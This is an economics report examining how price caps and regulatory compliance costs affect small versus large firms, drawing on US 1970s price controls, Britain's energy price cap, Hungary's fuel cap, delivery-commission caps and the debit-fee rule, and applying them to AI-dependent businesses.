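Singla (2023), in *Regulatory Costs and Market Power*, tests whether compliance costs help large firms grow at the expense of small ones. US agencies estimate how much major regulations will cost the affected firms. Singla used machine learning to extract these estimates from federal documents issued between 1970 and 2018 and match them to industries. The estimated costs average $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large ones.

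Singla's finding seems to contradict Trebbi and colleagues, who find the lowest burden at the smallest firms. But Singla uses official cost estimates that include machinery, while Trebbi and colleagues use what firms actually paid their staff. If a small firm ignored a rule, Singla's data would still include the cost of complying, but the payroll data would not.

Singla then compared small and large firms in the same industry, state and year. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell by 1.5% at small firms and rose by 1.4% at large ones. Mark-ups rose at firms where they were already highest and did not change at the typical firm. Regulations that agencies proposed but never adopted had no effect on concentration, which makes it less likely that another trend in those industries was responsible. Singla estimates that rising regulatory costs explain 31–37% of the growth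 in market power. That figure relies on extending the estimated effects to several decades of rising costs.

The study covers only social regulation, such as environmental and workplace safety rules, because agencies do not estimate the costs of economic regulation, which includes price rules. Much of the cost of complying with social regulation is for equipment that a price rule would not require. Incumbents also cannot raise a capped price after their rivals leave, so Singla's evidence more strongly supports the claim that compliance costs shrink small firms than the claim that a price cap would leave incumbents with more market power.

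Privacy law may be a closer comparison, since following it involves a lot of documentation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. One found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that firms stored 26% less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, the more robust finding is that small firms bore the costs and the resulting concentration benefited large ones.

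### American price controls, 1971–1974

The United States has tried limiting profit margins across most of its economy. President Nixon froze most prices and wages in August 1971 to fight inflation. Three months later, a programme called Phase II replaced the freeze with a set of rules. A new Price Commission wrote them, and the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency, helped enforce them. Controls lasted in various forms until April 1974.

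Manufacturers and service firms could raise prices only to cover higher costs. Bosworth (1972), in *Phase II*, explains that they had to divide those costs into labour, materials, other operating costs and overhead per unit of output. Overhead per unit depended on expected sales. A firm with $1 million of overhead had a unit overhead of $10 if it expected to sell 100,000 units and $11.11 if it expected to sell 90,000, so a pessimistic forecast could help to justify a higher price.

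Productivity was also hard to measure. At first the commission let each firm estimate its own future productivity gains, to be subtracted from its labour costs. This penalised firms that had become much more efficient, and firms asking for price increases submitted abnormally low estimates. The commission switched to industry-wide figures, which work much like an efficiency target. An AI price rule based on each firm's own forecast of its savings would give firms the same reason to underestimate them.

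The controls also limited profit margins. A firm that raised its prices could not earn a higher profit per dollar of sales than the average of its best two years out of the three before the controls. If those margins were 6%, 8% and 9%, the limit was 8.5%. Unless the regulator makes exceptions for growing firms that have earned little, a limit set this way favours firms with a record of high profits. But *Controls and Inflation* (Kosters and Ahalt, 1977) points out that the limit did not apply to firms that kept their prices at or below the base level. Under that rule, a firm that used AI to cut its costs and left its price at $100 could have kept the entire gain. A limit meant to capture AI-enabled profit gains would have to cover firms whose prices had not changed, so many more firms would need to document their profits.

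Shops had a simpler rule. They could keep their percentage mark-up on the invoice cost of goods but could not add anything for higher wages or rent. According to Bosworth, the rule was easy to follow because it matched how shops already set prices. But it was less accurate because, like Hungary's cap, it left out overheads.

Phase II also varied the paperwork by size:

| Firm | What it had to do |
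|---|---|
| Annual sales of $100 million or more | Give notice of price increases and wait for approval |
| Annual sales of $50 million to $100 million | Report price changes every quarter |
| Annual sales below $50 million | Follow the same rules without reporting, and face a possible audit |
| 60 employees or fewer | Nothing, after an exemption in May 1972 |

The top group contained about 1,300 companies, according to Time's *The Economy*. Small firms filed nothing, but until the exemption they still had to know whether they were obeying the law. The economist Alan Greenspan, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, feared that many firms kept only hazy records of their productivity and profit margins and would have little idea whether a price increase was legal. Even a firm below the reporting threshold must still build product-by-product accounts if it has none, or risk raising prices illegally.

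Large companies had heavier formal duties, but they could sometimes negotiate relief. The commission let some companies that sold many products change individual prices without justifying each one, as long as their average increase stayed within 2%, later 1.8%. It eventually limited the individual increases too. Ford cut the prices of some of its best-selling models in 1972, and Time suggested that it may have done so to avoid the enormous paperwork of sending refunds to everyone who had bought a car in the first quarter.

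In January 1973 the government ended most advance approvals and kept quarterly reporting only for firms with sales above $250 million. Inflation then surged, and a second freeze followed in June. Kosters and Ahalt do not blame the lighter requirements, because most of the largest price increases would have been legal under Phase II and costs had also risen. This suggests that a regulator can reduce reporting without a collapse in compliance, although part of this evidence comes from quarterly reports filed by larger firms.

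Historians and economists have mostly judged the controls by their effect on the whole economy. Rockoff (1984), in *Drastic Measures*, a history of American price controls since colonial times, concludes that controls can sometimes do more good than harm, for instance by limiting the unemployment that usually accompanies falling inflation. Blinder and Newton, in *The 1971–1974 controls program and the price level*, judge that, on most of the evidence, the controls held down profit margins more than wages. Owners therefore appear to have borne more of the cost than workers, but these conclusions do not show whether small-firm owners lost more than large-firm owners. The design of Phase II suggests that large firms did most of the filing, while small firms faced more uncertainty.

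### Could AI do the paperwork?

AI could make compliance cheaper because it can sort invoices by product, draft reports and compare a firm's records with a regulator's rules. If it cut the $200,000 compliance bill to $50,000 at both firms in the example, the large firm would save 15 cents a unit and the small firm would save $3. The small firm would then break even under the $86 cap instead of losing $3 a unit. AI might also give small firms some of the expertise that large firms get by hiring specialists, a practice that Trebbi and colleagues identify as a source of scale economies.

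*CTRAG* (2026) uses a language model to check an organisation's documents against regulatory requirements. It first retrieves the relevant passages, so that someone can check the evidence for its conclusions. The paper also notes that language models sometimes invent facts, that their conclusions can be hard to explain or trace to a source, and that evidence for compliance is often scattered across many kinds of documents. These problems matter more to a firm with nobody on staff who can spot a mistake.

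The faster bookkeeping in Choi and Xie's study is indirect evidence that AI makes the underlying records cheaper to produce. But ordinary monthly accounts do not show the cost of each product. There is also no good evidence yet that AI has lowered small firms' compliance costs by more than large firms'. Large firms have generally adopted AI first and may do the same when automating compliance. Regulators may also ask for more reports if they see that reports have become cheap to produce. Researchers could measure the effect on small and large firms by recording the staff hours and outside fees each spends on the same filing, before and after they start using AI.

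## Capped prices when input costs rise

Compliance costs weaken a firm slowly, but a jump in input costs can put it out of business within months if a cap stops it from raising its prices. This is a margin squeeze, which can also happen when a rival sets the firm's input costs and the firm cannot raise its prices to match. The best evidence comes from household energy in Britain and motor fuel in Hungary, so applying it to AI is an inference.

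### Running out of cash before the review

Suppose a regulator caps the price of a set of accounts using last year's average costs. An AI company charges each bookkeeper $15 a job, other costs are $60 a job, and the regulator adds 10%, so the cap is $82.50. The AI company then doubles its charge to $30. A job now costs $90, and the bookkeeper loses $7.50 on each one until the regulator next reviews the cap. At 1,000 jobs a month, a firm with $20,000 in the bank runs out of money in the third month. A review after six months would raise the cap to $99 and make the jobs profitable again, but it would come too late for this firm.

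Another bookkeeping firm could survive the same six months if it had $45,000 in reserve or ran its own model at an unchanged cost. It could also survive by hedging, for example with a contract that fixes the AI charge for a year.

The loss per job is the same for a firm of any size, so a firm with 20,000 jobs a month loses twenty times as much as one with 1,000 and needs twenty times the cash. The fixed costs in earlier examples differ because they are always higher per unit for the firm with fewer units. A margin squeeze hurts small firms more only if they have fewer hedges, less cash per unit sold or no supply of their own.

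### How Britain capped household energy prices

British energy suppliers buy gas and electricity wholesale and sell them to homes and businesses. In January 2019 the energy regulator, Ofgem, began to cap what suppliers could charge households on default tariffs, which customers pay if they have not chosen a particular deal. The Competition and Markets Authority had found that 70% of the six largest suppliers' customers were on expensive default tariffs, and that customers were paying £1.4 billion a year more than they would in a fully competitive market.

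Ofgem worked out the cap by adding up what an efficient supplier would spend on wholesale energy, networks, government policy schemes, smart meters and its own operations. It then added a profit margin and some "headroom" for unexpected costs. The cap applied to the daily standing charge and the price of each unit of energy, so a household that used more still paid more.

Ofgem based the wholesale part of the cap on average prices over an earlier six-month period and then fixed the cap for six months, so it always lagged behind the market. *Review of Ofgem's regulation of the energy supply market* (2022), which Ofgem commissioned from the consulting firm Oxera, explains why the lag hurt suppliers more than it helped them. When wholesale prices fell, a supplier could in principle earn a windfall by still charging the old cap, but rivals would undercut it with cheaper fixed deals. When wholesale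 prices rose, the supplier could not charge more than the cap and bore the whole difference. For example, if energy for one household became £100 cheaper, competition might leave the supplier £30 of the gain, but if it became £100 more expensive, the supplier lost the full £100.

The weekly average wholesale price of gas rose nearly six-fold between February and December 2021. Oxera calculated that if Ofgem had based the cap on prices on 22 December, the fuel component alone would have reached £2,630 a year for a typical household. The actual cap, which covered fuel and all other costs, was about £1,280. It rose to £1,971 in April 2022.

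The low cap also attracted customers. Between April 2021 and April 2022, the number of customers on capped tariffs rose from about 15 million to 22 million. When a customer's fixed deal ended, the supplier had to buy energy at the market price but could charge only the capped price. From late 2020, even a supplier that always bought energy six months ahead paid more for it than the cap allowed it to recover.

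### Who failed, and who paid

Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 British energy suppliers failed, according to *The energy supplier market* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Ofgem moved nearly 2.4 million customers of 28 of these suppliers to other companies without interrupting their supply. The 29th, Bulb, had about 1.6 million customers, and the government paid an administrator to keep it running.

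Ofgem estimated that the failures of energy suppliers would cost £2.7 billion, or about £94 per customer, which suppliers would recover through higher bills. This estimate excludes the supplier Bulb. The government spent £0.9 billion on Bulb in 2021–22 and budgeted another £1.0 billion for the following year, though it could get money back by selling the company.

Most of the £2.7 billion came from the cap. A company that took over a failed supplier's customers had to buy energy for them at the market price but could charge them only the capped price. It claimed the difference from a levy on all energy bills. By the time of the audit, Ofgem had approved £1.8 billion of claims for 2.2 million customers, more than £800 per customer. Claims for customers' advance payments to their old suppliers came to only about £70 million by the end of 2021. The cap therefore postponed part of the price increase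 and spread it over everyone's bills.

Citizens Advice estimated that moving to a new tariff also cost the average customer of a failed firm £30 a month until their original contract would have ended. However, the National Audit Office notes that some households had paid less for energy in earlier years because the new suppliers competed on price.

### Was the cap to blame?

Administrators reported on why 24 of the 29 suppliers failed. The National Audit Office found that 18 of these reports mentioned the price cap and 17 mentioned insufficient hedging. Many reports must have mentioned both, so the counts don't show which mattered more. Ofgem's chief executive told MPs that the rise in gas prices, the cap, and suppliers' weak finances caused the failures.

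Every failed supplier in Oxera's sample owed more than it owned. Many grew by taking customers' payments in advance and spending the money on running the business, which works only while new customers keep arriving. Others entered when wholesale prices were low and undercut rivals that had already bought energy at higher prices, but did not buy enough in advance themselves. Green Supplier, which failed in September 2021, had bought none of its customers' energy for the coming winter as late as July, according to Argus Media's *Regulation could have reduced market failure*.

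Avro, another supplier that failed that September, shows how such a company could look healthy. In the 18 months to June 2019 it lost £28.0 million, and its short-term debts exceeded its short-term assets by £27.5 million. Yet its operations brought in £4.8 million more cash than they used. Its directors told shareholders it could meet its debts, and its auditors reported no serious doubt about its survival.

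Ofgem let such companies in because it wanted more competition. It did not require owners to invest a minimum amount, and after 2002 it never formally refused a licence, though some applicants withdrew when warned that it might. Oxera describes entry as a "free bet", because owners kept the profits if prices stayed low and lost little of their own money if prices rose. Suppliers also got another source of free credit by collecting money all year for a renewable energy scheme that they paid into only once a year.

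The National Audit Office thinks many of these firms would have failed even without the cap. By April 2021, most of the small and medium-sized suppliers that later failed had more than half their customers on fixed-price deals, so they could not have raised those customers' prices during the contract anyway. The 29 failures also include suppliers to businesses, whose prices Ofgem does not cap. Ofgem had already proposed tighter rules after a series of failures in 2018, before the cap on default tariffs began.

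Competition would have limited price increases as well. A supplier with no hedges needed to charge the full market price immediately, while a rival that had bought a year's energy in advance could charge much less and still cover its costs. Customers who were free to switch would have moved to the rival.

The cap nonetheless made matters worse for suppliers with moderate reserves or partial hedges, which might have lasted until the next update if they could have raised some prices sooner. Before the crisis, it had seldom constrained newer suppliers, which on average charged less than the limit. It became binding when costs jumped, and Ofgem had not tested in any depth what would happen then. Ofgem's early modelling dealt mainly with the six largest suppliers, although the regulator understood that small ones were more vulnerable. Kubiak reported that a committee of MPs criticised both Ofgem's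 regulation and the cap's design.

The five large suppliers that remained of the original six cut their costs after 2019 and still made losses under the cap, but they survived. Some belonged to groups that also generated electricity, so high wholesale prices could bring profits to one part of the group while the supply business lost money. Size alone did not guarantee survival, since Bulb failed despite being the seventh-largest supplier, with more customers than many firms that survived.

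### The British market afterwards

Small and medium-sized suppliers have not recovered. Cornwall Insight, an energy consultancy, estimates that their share of the household market peaked at more than 31% before the crisis. The supplier counts in the table come from the National Audit Office and Ofgem's *Retail market indicators*.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Household energy suppliers | 70 (mid-2018) | 17 (June 2026) |
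| Share of small and medium-sized suppliers | Over 31% (peak) | 8.6% (spring 2025) |

The National Audit Office gives a higher figure, about 40% in September 2021, for the share of companies that had entered since the market opened. That group includes entrants that had grown large. One of them, Octopus, has since become the country's biggest electricity supplier, according to Ofgem, helped by taking over Bulb. The six largest companies held 92% of the market in spring 2025, but the company that gained most was a newcomer to the industry.

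Concentration may increase further. Cornwall Insight calculates that E.ON's acquisition of OVO would leave five firms supplying 90% of homes. But the surviving suppliers have not earned much so far. In *State of the Market Energy Retail Highlights January 2026* (2026), Ofgem expected suppliers' combined profit from households to fall from £0.88 billion in 2024 to £0.27 billion in 2025, or about £10 per household, partly because suppliers were offering tariffs well below the cap. Small firms have lost market share, but there is little sign yet that large firms can charge what they like.

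In October 2022 Ofgem began updating the cap every three months instead of six, which halved the longest time a supplier could be stuck with an outdated price. It raised the cap's profit allowance in 2023. It also introduced a temporary charge on suppliers that won customers after wholesale prices had fallen well below the level assumed in the cap. The money went to each customer's old supplier, which might have already bought energy at the higher price. The charge made hedging safer, but it also made it harder for new companies to win customers with cheap energy.

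*The Ofgem Review* (2026), from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, counts 30 supplier failures in the crisis and lists the main changes to the rules on supplier finances. Suppliers must now hold a minimum amount of capital and manage their risks responsibly, and Ofgem can order them to set aside customers' advance payments. The capital requirement rises with the number of customers, so it does not put small suppliers at a disadvantage the way a fixed fee would. It still favours companies that can raise money cheaply, and critics told the National Audit Office that the reforms could keep out new suppliers with better ideas.

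The rules have made supplier failures less common but have not ended them. Two suppliers failed in 2025–26, according to Ofgem's *Supplier financial resilience report 2026* (2026), and Ofgem found new companies for their customers through competitive processes. When Rebel Energy failed in 2025, its 84,000 customers went to British Gas, one of the original incumbents. Ofgem also returned about £86.5 million to consumers from levies raised for earlier failures.

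### Hungary's filling stations

British suppliers bought energy on an open wholesale market. Many of Hungary's independent filling stations bought their fuel from MOL, a competitor that owns the country's only large oil refinery and its biggest chain of filling stations.

On 15 November 2021 the Hungarian government capped petrol and diesel at 480 forints a litre. This cap stayed fixed as oil prices rose, whereas the mark-up cap the government later imposed on groceries moved with the price that shops paid. At first the government capped only the price at the pump, so an independent station that paid 500 forints for a litre would have lost 20 forints on it before paying for staff or electricity.

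Early in 2022 the government extended the 480-forint limit to the wholesale price. Stations no longer had to sell fuel for less than they paid for it, but a station that bought and sold at 480 had no margin to cover its overheads. Stations with busy shops could make up some of the shortfall there, unlike those that sold little except fuel.

MOL was in a stronger position than independent owners, who had neither a refinery nor a parent company. It also lost revenue on every litre it sold below the market price, but it earned a refining profit from Russian crude, which became much cheaper than other oil after the invasion of Ukraine. The government taxed part of that profit. The foreign chains had no refinery in Hungary, but they had large parent companies to absorb their losses.

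The government paid small stations a subsidy on each litre, which directly offset the squeeze. It also gave itself the power to appoint another operator if a station stopped selling fuel. That power protected drivers in places with a single station, but it could also have handed an independent's business to a larger company.

Importers had little reason to bring in fuel that they would have to sell at a loss, so MOL had to meet more of the demand. Filling stations ran short in late 2022, and the government ended the cap on 6 December. The independents' trade association had repeatedly warned that its members would close, and some stations stopped selling fuel for a time. The warnings do not show how many stations closed permanently. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare the change in the number of independent stations over the period of the cap with the change in a neighbouring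 country that let prices rise.

MOL probably gained customers when other stations ran out of fuel, but earned less per litre than it would have without the cap. Its market share could therefore have risen while its profits fell, so market share is a poor measure of what an incumbent gains under a price cap.

### Firms that build on a supplier's AI model

A company that sells a product built on a rented AI model depends on its supplier and may also compete with it, since AI developers sell their own applications. Narechania and Sitaraman's concern about companies that operate in two layers applies here, and *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* offers a way to analyze the economics.

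The paper models one AI provider and two identical firms that compete for the same customers. Both firms fine-tune the provider's model, which means training it further on specialised data for their field. The paper's example is legal software, where Harvey and Thomson Reuters both fine-tuned OpenAI's models to build assistants for lawyers. Preparing the data can be expensive, and Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions.

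The provider charges the firms twice, once for fine-tuning and again each time a customer uses the product, which is called inference. Each firm's profit is

profit = (P − I) × sales − F × V − c × V²

where P is its price, I is the inference charge per use, F is the fine-tuning charge per unit of data, V is the amount of data and c is the firm's own cost of preparing it. The last term is squared because each additional unit of data is harder to prepare than the one before. More data makes a better product. Sales rise with a firm's quality and fall with its price, and some customers move to the other firm if it is cheaper or better.

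The provider sets its charges first. The firms then decide how much data to use, and set their prices after seeing each other's quality. The paper compares three policies. Rules that make prices easier to compare strengthen price competition, and rules against false claims about AI products strengthen competition on quality. The third policy subsidizes the provider's computing costs.

| Policy | Consumers | AI provider | Firms using the model |
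|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger price competition | Gain only if computing or data preparation is expensive | Gains, unless competition on quality is intense | May gain or lose |
| Stronger quality competition | Always gain | Always gains | Always lose |
| Computing subsidy | Always gain, but by more than the subsidy costs only if computing and data preparation are cheap | Always gains | Lose if computing is expensive |

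The top row is the most surprising. Price competition can harm consumers because a firm with a thin margin earns less from each customer that better quality attracts, so it spends less on fine-tuning. The provider responds by charging less for fine-tuning, which restores some of the quality and can even leave the firms with higher profits than before. Whether consumers gain depends on which effect is larger. (The paper's policy discussion reverses some of these conditions. The table follows its formal results and its abstract.)

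The paper studies competition policy and subsidies and does not model a price cap. Its provider cannot squeeze a rival because it sells nothing to consumers. But the paper's equations show what changes if the provider raises the inference charge while a cap holds P fixed.

Without a cap, and with quality unchanged, the firms pass on a share of the increase equal to

(1 + t) / (2 + t)

where t measures how strongly customers respond to a difference between the two firms' prices. The share is half when t is 0, as for the monopolist with straight-line demand, two thirds when t is 1, and close to the whole increase when competition is fierce. With a binding cap it is zero, and the firms bear all of it.

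They would then cut quality. Under a cap, each firm's most profitable amount of data is

V = ((1 + s) × (cap − I) − F) / 2c

where s measures how strongly customers respond to a difference in quality. Suppose the cap is 20 cents above the inference charge, s is 0.5, F is 10 cents and c is 10 cents. The firm uses one unit of data. If the provider raises the inference charge by 5 cents, the firm uses 0.625 units. Its margin per use has fallen by a quarter and its fine-tuning by more than a third.

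If the provider charged more, it would lose some sales because the firms' product would be worse, but none because of a price increase, since customers would still pay the capped price. Capping only the firms' prices therefore removes one reason for the provider not to charge more.

Suppose the provider also sells accounts directly to the public. Its model costs $5 a job to run, other costs are $60 a job for everyone, and the price cap is $82.50. The provider earns $17.50 on each job it does itself. If it charges an independent bookkeeper $22.50 a job for the model, it earns the same $17.50 on each job the bookkeeper does, and the bookkeeper breaks even. At $30, the bookkeeper loses $7.50 a job and eventually closes.

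The provider gains nothing immediately from the higher charge, because it makes as much from supplying an equally efficient bookkeeper as from doing the work itself. It would earn more by supplying a bookkeeper whose other costs were only $55, since it could charge that one $27.50. It has a reason to drive bookkeepers out only if it expects a later benefit, such as higher prices once the cap ends or protection from a bookkeeper that might switch to a cheaper model. In this example, small firms are more likely to stay open under the cap but lose their margin to the provider.

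This depends on the provider having some market power. If Goldstein and Salib are right that other developers can match a leading model within about six months, a bookkeeper facing a $22.50 charge can switch providers. Switching is harder for a firm with a fine-tuned model, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the firm does not receive a copy. The firm keeps its prepared data but has to pay another provider to train a model on it.

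AI developers are mostly cutting their prices, which lowers costs for the small firms that buy from them. But a developer whose computing costs jump, as Anthropic's recently did, could try to pass the increase on to its customers. Small firms that buy AI as part of other software can also face price increases, as QuickBooks users have.

A conventional price cap would leave firms exposed to such an increase for much longer than British energy suppliers were, because regulators commonly review caps only every four or five years. A regulator could reduce the risk to small firms without hedges by letting the cap rise automatically with AI charges, much as Ofgem now updates its cap for wholesale energy every quarter. But energy suppliers buy at a market price that no single seller sets. If one AI provider supplied most of the capped firms, it could raise its charge under an automatic adjustment,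 and the firms' customers would pay the whole increase.

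## How capped firms pass the burden to small customers

If an AI provider can squeeze the profits of the small firms that depend on it, a regulator could cap the provider's price instead of theirs, as some utility-pricing proposals would. The small firms would then pay less for the capped service, but the provider would have a reason to recover the lost income elsewhere. It could raise charges that the cap doesn't cover, cut back on service, or focus on customers who still pay full price. Small firms have little power to resist, and the provider loses little if any one of them leaves.

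Two American caps, on food-delivery commissions and on debit-card fees, put firms in this position. Neither had anything to do with AI.

Delivery platforms such as DoorDash and Uber Eats collect a commission from the restaurant and a fee from the diner. In a hypothetical example, a platform takes 30% of a $30 order, or $9, plus a $5 fee, and spends $11 on the courier and other costs, leaving a profit of $3. If a city caps commissions for independent restaurants at 15%, the platform collects only $4.50 from the restaurant and loses $1.50 on the order, but it still earns $3 on the same order from an exempt chain. The platform can raise the diner's fee, steer diners towards chains, or stop delivering to distant addresses, where its costs are highest. Economists call the fee increase a waterbed effect, because pushing one price down makes another rise.

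### Delivery commissions in American cities

San Francisco became the first city to cap delivery commissions on 13 April 2020, when the pandemic had closed restaurant dining rooms. By March 2021, 68 cities and states had done the same. The day after Jersey City imposed a 10% cap, Uber Eats added a $3 charge for customers and reduced its delivery range, according to *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026). DoorDash responded to Chicago's cap by adding a $2.50 "Chicago Fee" to each order.

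*Regulating Powerful Platforms* (Li and Wang, 2024) compares restaurants in 14 cities and states that introduced caps between April and July 2020 with similar restaurants in 54 places that introduced them later. For each type of restaurant, it subtracts the change in the comparison places from the change in the capped places over the same weeks. The paper uses phone-location data to count visits shorter than 20 minutes, which include both couriers and customers collecting their own food, and Visa card data to help estimate sales.

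| Effect of a cap | Independent restaurants | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Takeout visits | −2.5% | +4.5% |
| Sales after commission | −3.9% | +4.5% |
| Commission paid to platforms | −26.4% | +2.3% |

Li and Wang wanted to find out why independents lost, so every week they downloaded the page that one large platform showed visitors in each city. After a cap, the independents' share of the listed restaurants fell by 1.3 percentage points, and the share from outside the city rose by 3.5 points. The average delivery fee rose by about 40 cents and the estimated wait by a minute. The platforms lost 17.9% of their commission income, and Li and Wang calculate that they would have lost 30% if they had not reacted.

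Where Li and Wang could separate the channels, independent restaurants sold 2.0% less through the platforms but earned 4.2% more from those sales after commission. Their direct takeout sales fell by 2.9%, which Li and Wang attribute to fewer people noticing the restaurants on the apps. Total takeout income fell by 1.4%, but the fall was too small to distinguish from zero when the comparison used only closely matched restaurants.

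The 4.2% gain is surprisingly small. A restaurant whose commission drops from 30% to 15% keeps 85 cents of each dollar instead of 70, so even with 2% fewer sales it should keep about 19% more. Li and Wang had only ZIP-code totals for card spending, so their sales figures are less reliable than their visit counts.

The pandemic also makes the effect of the caps harder to isolate. About 86% of the independents were full-service restaurants, while 80% of the chains were fast-food outlets that had always relied on takeout. If the cities that adopted caps early also had stricter closures, chains might have gained on independents there without any cap. The results held when Li and Wang matched places on infection rates and on how much people stayed at home, but matching can only partly address this.

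### Did restaurants gain or lose?

Sullivan (2025), in *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market*, also finds that platforms shift the burden to diners, but finds a small gain for restaurants. He compared places that capped commissions at 15% or less with places that never did, using data from January 2020 to June 2021. DoorDash's fees for diners rose by about 28% after a cap, while the increases at Uber Eats and Grubhub were smaller and less certain. Platform orders fell by about 6%, close to the 6.8% drop in transactions that Li and Wang found, but orders placed directly with restaurants rose by 4.5%. Restaurant listings on the platforms rose by 8.8%.

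Sullivan then built a model of the market to work out who gains from a 15% cap. The lower commission alone would give restaurants $4.04 for each order the platforms handled before the cap. The platforms then raise diners' fees and lose orders, which reduces the gain to $2.89. More restaurants join the platforms, which costs them money and takes customers from nearby restaurants, and the gain falls to $2.28. Finally, restaurants cut their prices to compete, which leaves them with 92 cents. Competition among restaurants and the platforms' higher fees therefore use up 77% of the original benefit. Cheaper food makes up for most of the higher fees, so diners lose 46 cents per order overall.

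Li and Wang describe the caps as covering only independent restaurants, but Sullivan, who compiled the caps from news reports, finds that only 19% of those introduced before 2022 left out chains. Where a cap covered chains too, the platforms had no reason to promote chains over independents, so the growth in chains' sales needs another explanation.

Sullivan's model, by contrast, assumes that diners know about every restaurant nearby, so a platform cannot hurt a restaurant by moving it down the page. The model therefore leaves out the response that Li and Wang consider most important. Sullivan also simulates a cap that covers chains. Both results could be right if a cap on all commissions helps restaurants a little, while a cap on independents' commissions alone gives platforms a reason to favour chains. Researchers could test this by comparing cities that exempted chains from their caps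 with cities that did not.

Neither study uses restaurants' accounts, so neither measures profit directly. In *A Tale Of A Three-Sided Market*, a policy paper critical of delivery regulation, Mandel and Fung (2026) write that New York City's cap reduced small businesses' orders and revenue. Lower revenue does not necessarily mean lower profit if the commission on each order also fell.

In Sullivan's model, a 15% commission cap lowers the combined benefit to diners, restaurants and platforms, but a 26% cap raises it by 6 cents an order. A rule that also froze diners' fees and lowered commissions until the platforms just broke even would raise it by $1.81. This gain is much larger because the freeze stops platforms from raising diners' fees, which is their main way to recover lost income.

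In *Regulating Platform Fees*, Wang and Wright (2025) calculate the efficient fee as the platform's marginal cost plus a supplier's mark-up on direct sales, minus its mark-up on platform sales. If delivery costs the platform $4, and a restaurant makes $8 on a direct order and $5 on a platform order, the efficient fee is $7. The diner then pays exactly $4 more for delivery than for collecting the same meal. To set this fee, a regulator would have to know both mark-ups, which differ between restaurants.

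Less populated areas may have the most to lose. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, began considering a rule on delivery fees, mainly to address hidden charges. In *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees in Online Food Delivery Services*, Albrecht, Fruits and colleagues (2026) warn that a disclosure rule could work like a price cap if it restricted fees that vary with distance or demand, and that platforms would then withdraw from places that are expensive to serve. This is a prediction, but Uber Eats did shrink its delivery area in Jersey City.

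### How the debit-card cap became the price

When a customer pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the bank that issued the card and recovers it from the shop. In 2010 Congress passed the Durbin Amendment, which told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to make these fees "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of the transaction. The Fed's rule took effect in October 2011. It allows banks with at least $10 billion in assets to collect up to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the sale, according to PYMNTS's *Retailer's Win Court Battle Over Debit Interchange Fees*. (A bank that meets fraud-prevention standards may add a cent.)

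After the rule, the fee on the average debit purchase, which was a little under $40, fell from about 44 cents to about 23. Visa and Mastercard, which set the fees that banks collect, had set the fee on sales of $15 or less at about 1.55% plus 4 cents. After the rule, they set it at the legal maximum for small sales too.

| Sale | Fee before the cap | Fee under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 7.1 cents | 21.1 cents |
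| $5 | 11.8 cents | 21.3 cents |
| $10 | 19.5 cents | 21.5 cents |
| $15 | 27.3 cents | 21.8 cents |

The cap therefore raised the fee on any sale below about $11.33. The fee on a $2 coffee rose from under 4% of the price to more than 10%.

In a 2016 study that Li and Wang cite, the economist Zhu Wang explains why the discount disappeared. Low fees led coffee shops and vending-machine operators to accept cards. People who could use a card everywhere used it more often, including for large purchases, on which banks earned much more. Once the cap cut the fee on large purchases, the networks had less reason to subsidise small ones. A similar loss could follow a cap on any firm that charges some customers little because it earns more from others.

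Some businesses that make small sales are large, such as fast-food chains that sell $5 meals, though the largest chains can negotiate with the card networks. An independent furniture shop, which is small but makes larger sales, gained from the cap. In a survey of 420 merchants by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond and a research firm, about a quarter said their debit costs had risen, especially on small sales, and fewer than 10% said they had fallen. The rest saw no change or did not know. One reason so few reported lower costs is that many small merchants pay a single rate to a payment processor, which can keep any saving for itself.

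### Bank customers and exempt banks

Banks also made up part of the loss from their own customers. In a 2017 study, Mark Manuszak and Krzysztof Wozniak, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared banks above and below the $10 billion threshold. The capped banks offered fewer free accounts, raised monthly fees and required customers to keep larger balances, which is hardest for people with little money. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Half a Swipe, Whole Lot of Mess* (2026) also reports that banks cut debit rewards, hundreds of thousands of people left the banking system, and shops passed on little of what they saved. The centre opposes such caps, and its list of effects does not show how many of those people left because of the fee changes.

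Visa and Mastercard kept a separate, higher set of fees for banks below the threshold. According to Federal Reserve data, these exempt banks collected a little over 40 cents per transaction in the years after the cap, about as much as before, while capped banks collected about 24 cents. Manuszak and Wozniak found that exempt banks also adjusted their account charges after their larger rivals did.

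In the two-firm example, customers left the exempt small firm for the large firm with the capped price. Shops cannot avoid the exempt banks' higher fees this way, because network rules require a shop that takes one bank's Visa debit card to take every bank's. The cardholder chooses the bank and never sees the fee. An exemption protects small firms when their customers cannot easily switch to a capped rival, and here shops of all sizes pay for that protection through higher fees.

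### The rule in court

Corner Post, a truck stop near Watford City, North Dakota, has paid hundreds of thousands of dollars in debit-card fees since it opened in 2018. It argues that the Fed let banks collect far more than Congress intended. A small-business association and groups representing convenience stores and restaurants supported Corner Post in the Retail Litigation Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

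A federal judge ruled for Corner Post in August 2025 and threw out the Fed's rule, but left it in force during the appeal so that fees would not become completely unregulated. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit unanimously upheld the decision on 26 October 2026, according to KFGO's *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop* (2026). The court objected that the rule lets banks recover costs such as technology infrastructure and fraud prevention, and allows the same charge on every transaction regardless of processing cost. The Fed must write a new rule, but the order does not take effect until the Fed has had a chance to appeal further.

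Another appeals court had sided with the Fed in an earlier case, when courts still deferred to agencies' reading of unclear laws. The Sixth Circuit was due to hear a separate challenge in October 2026. In *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks*, Pizzolato (2026) identifies JPMorganChase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo as the banks with the most to lose.

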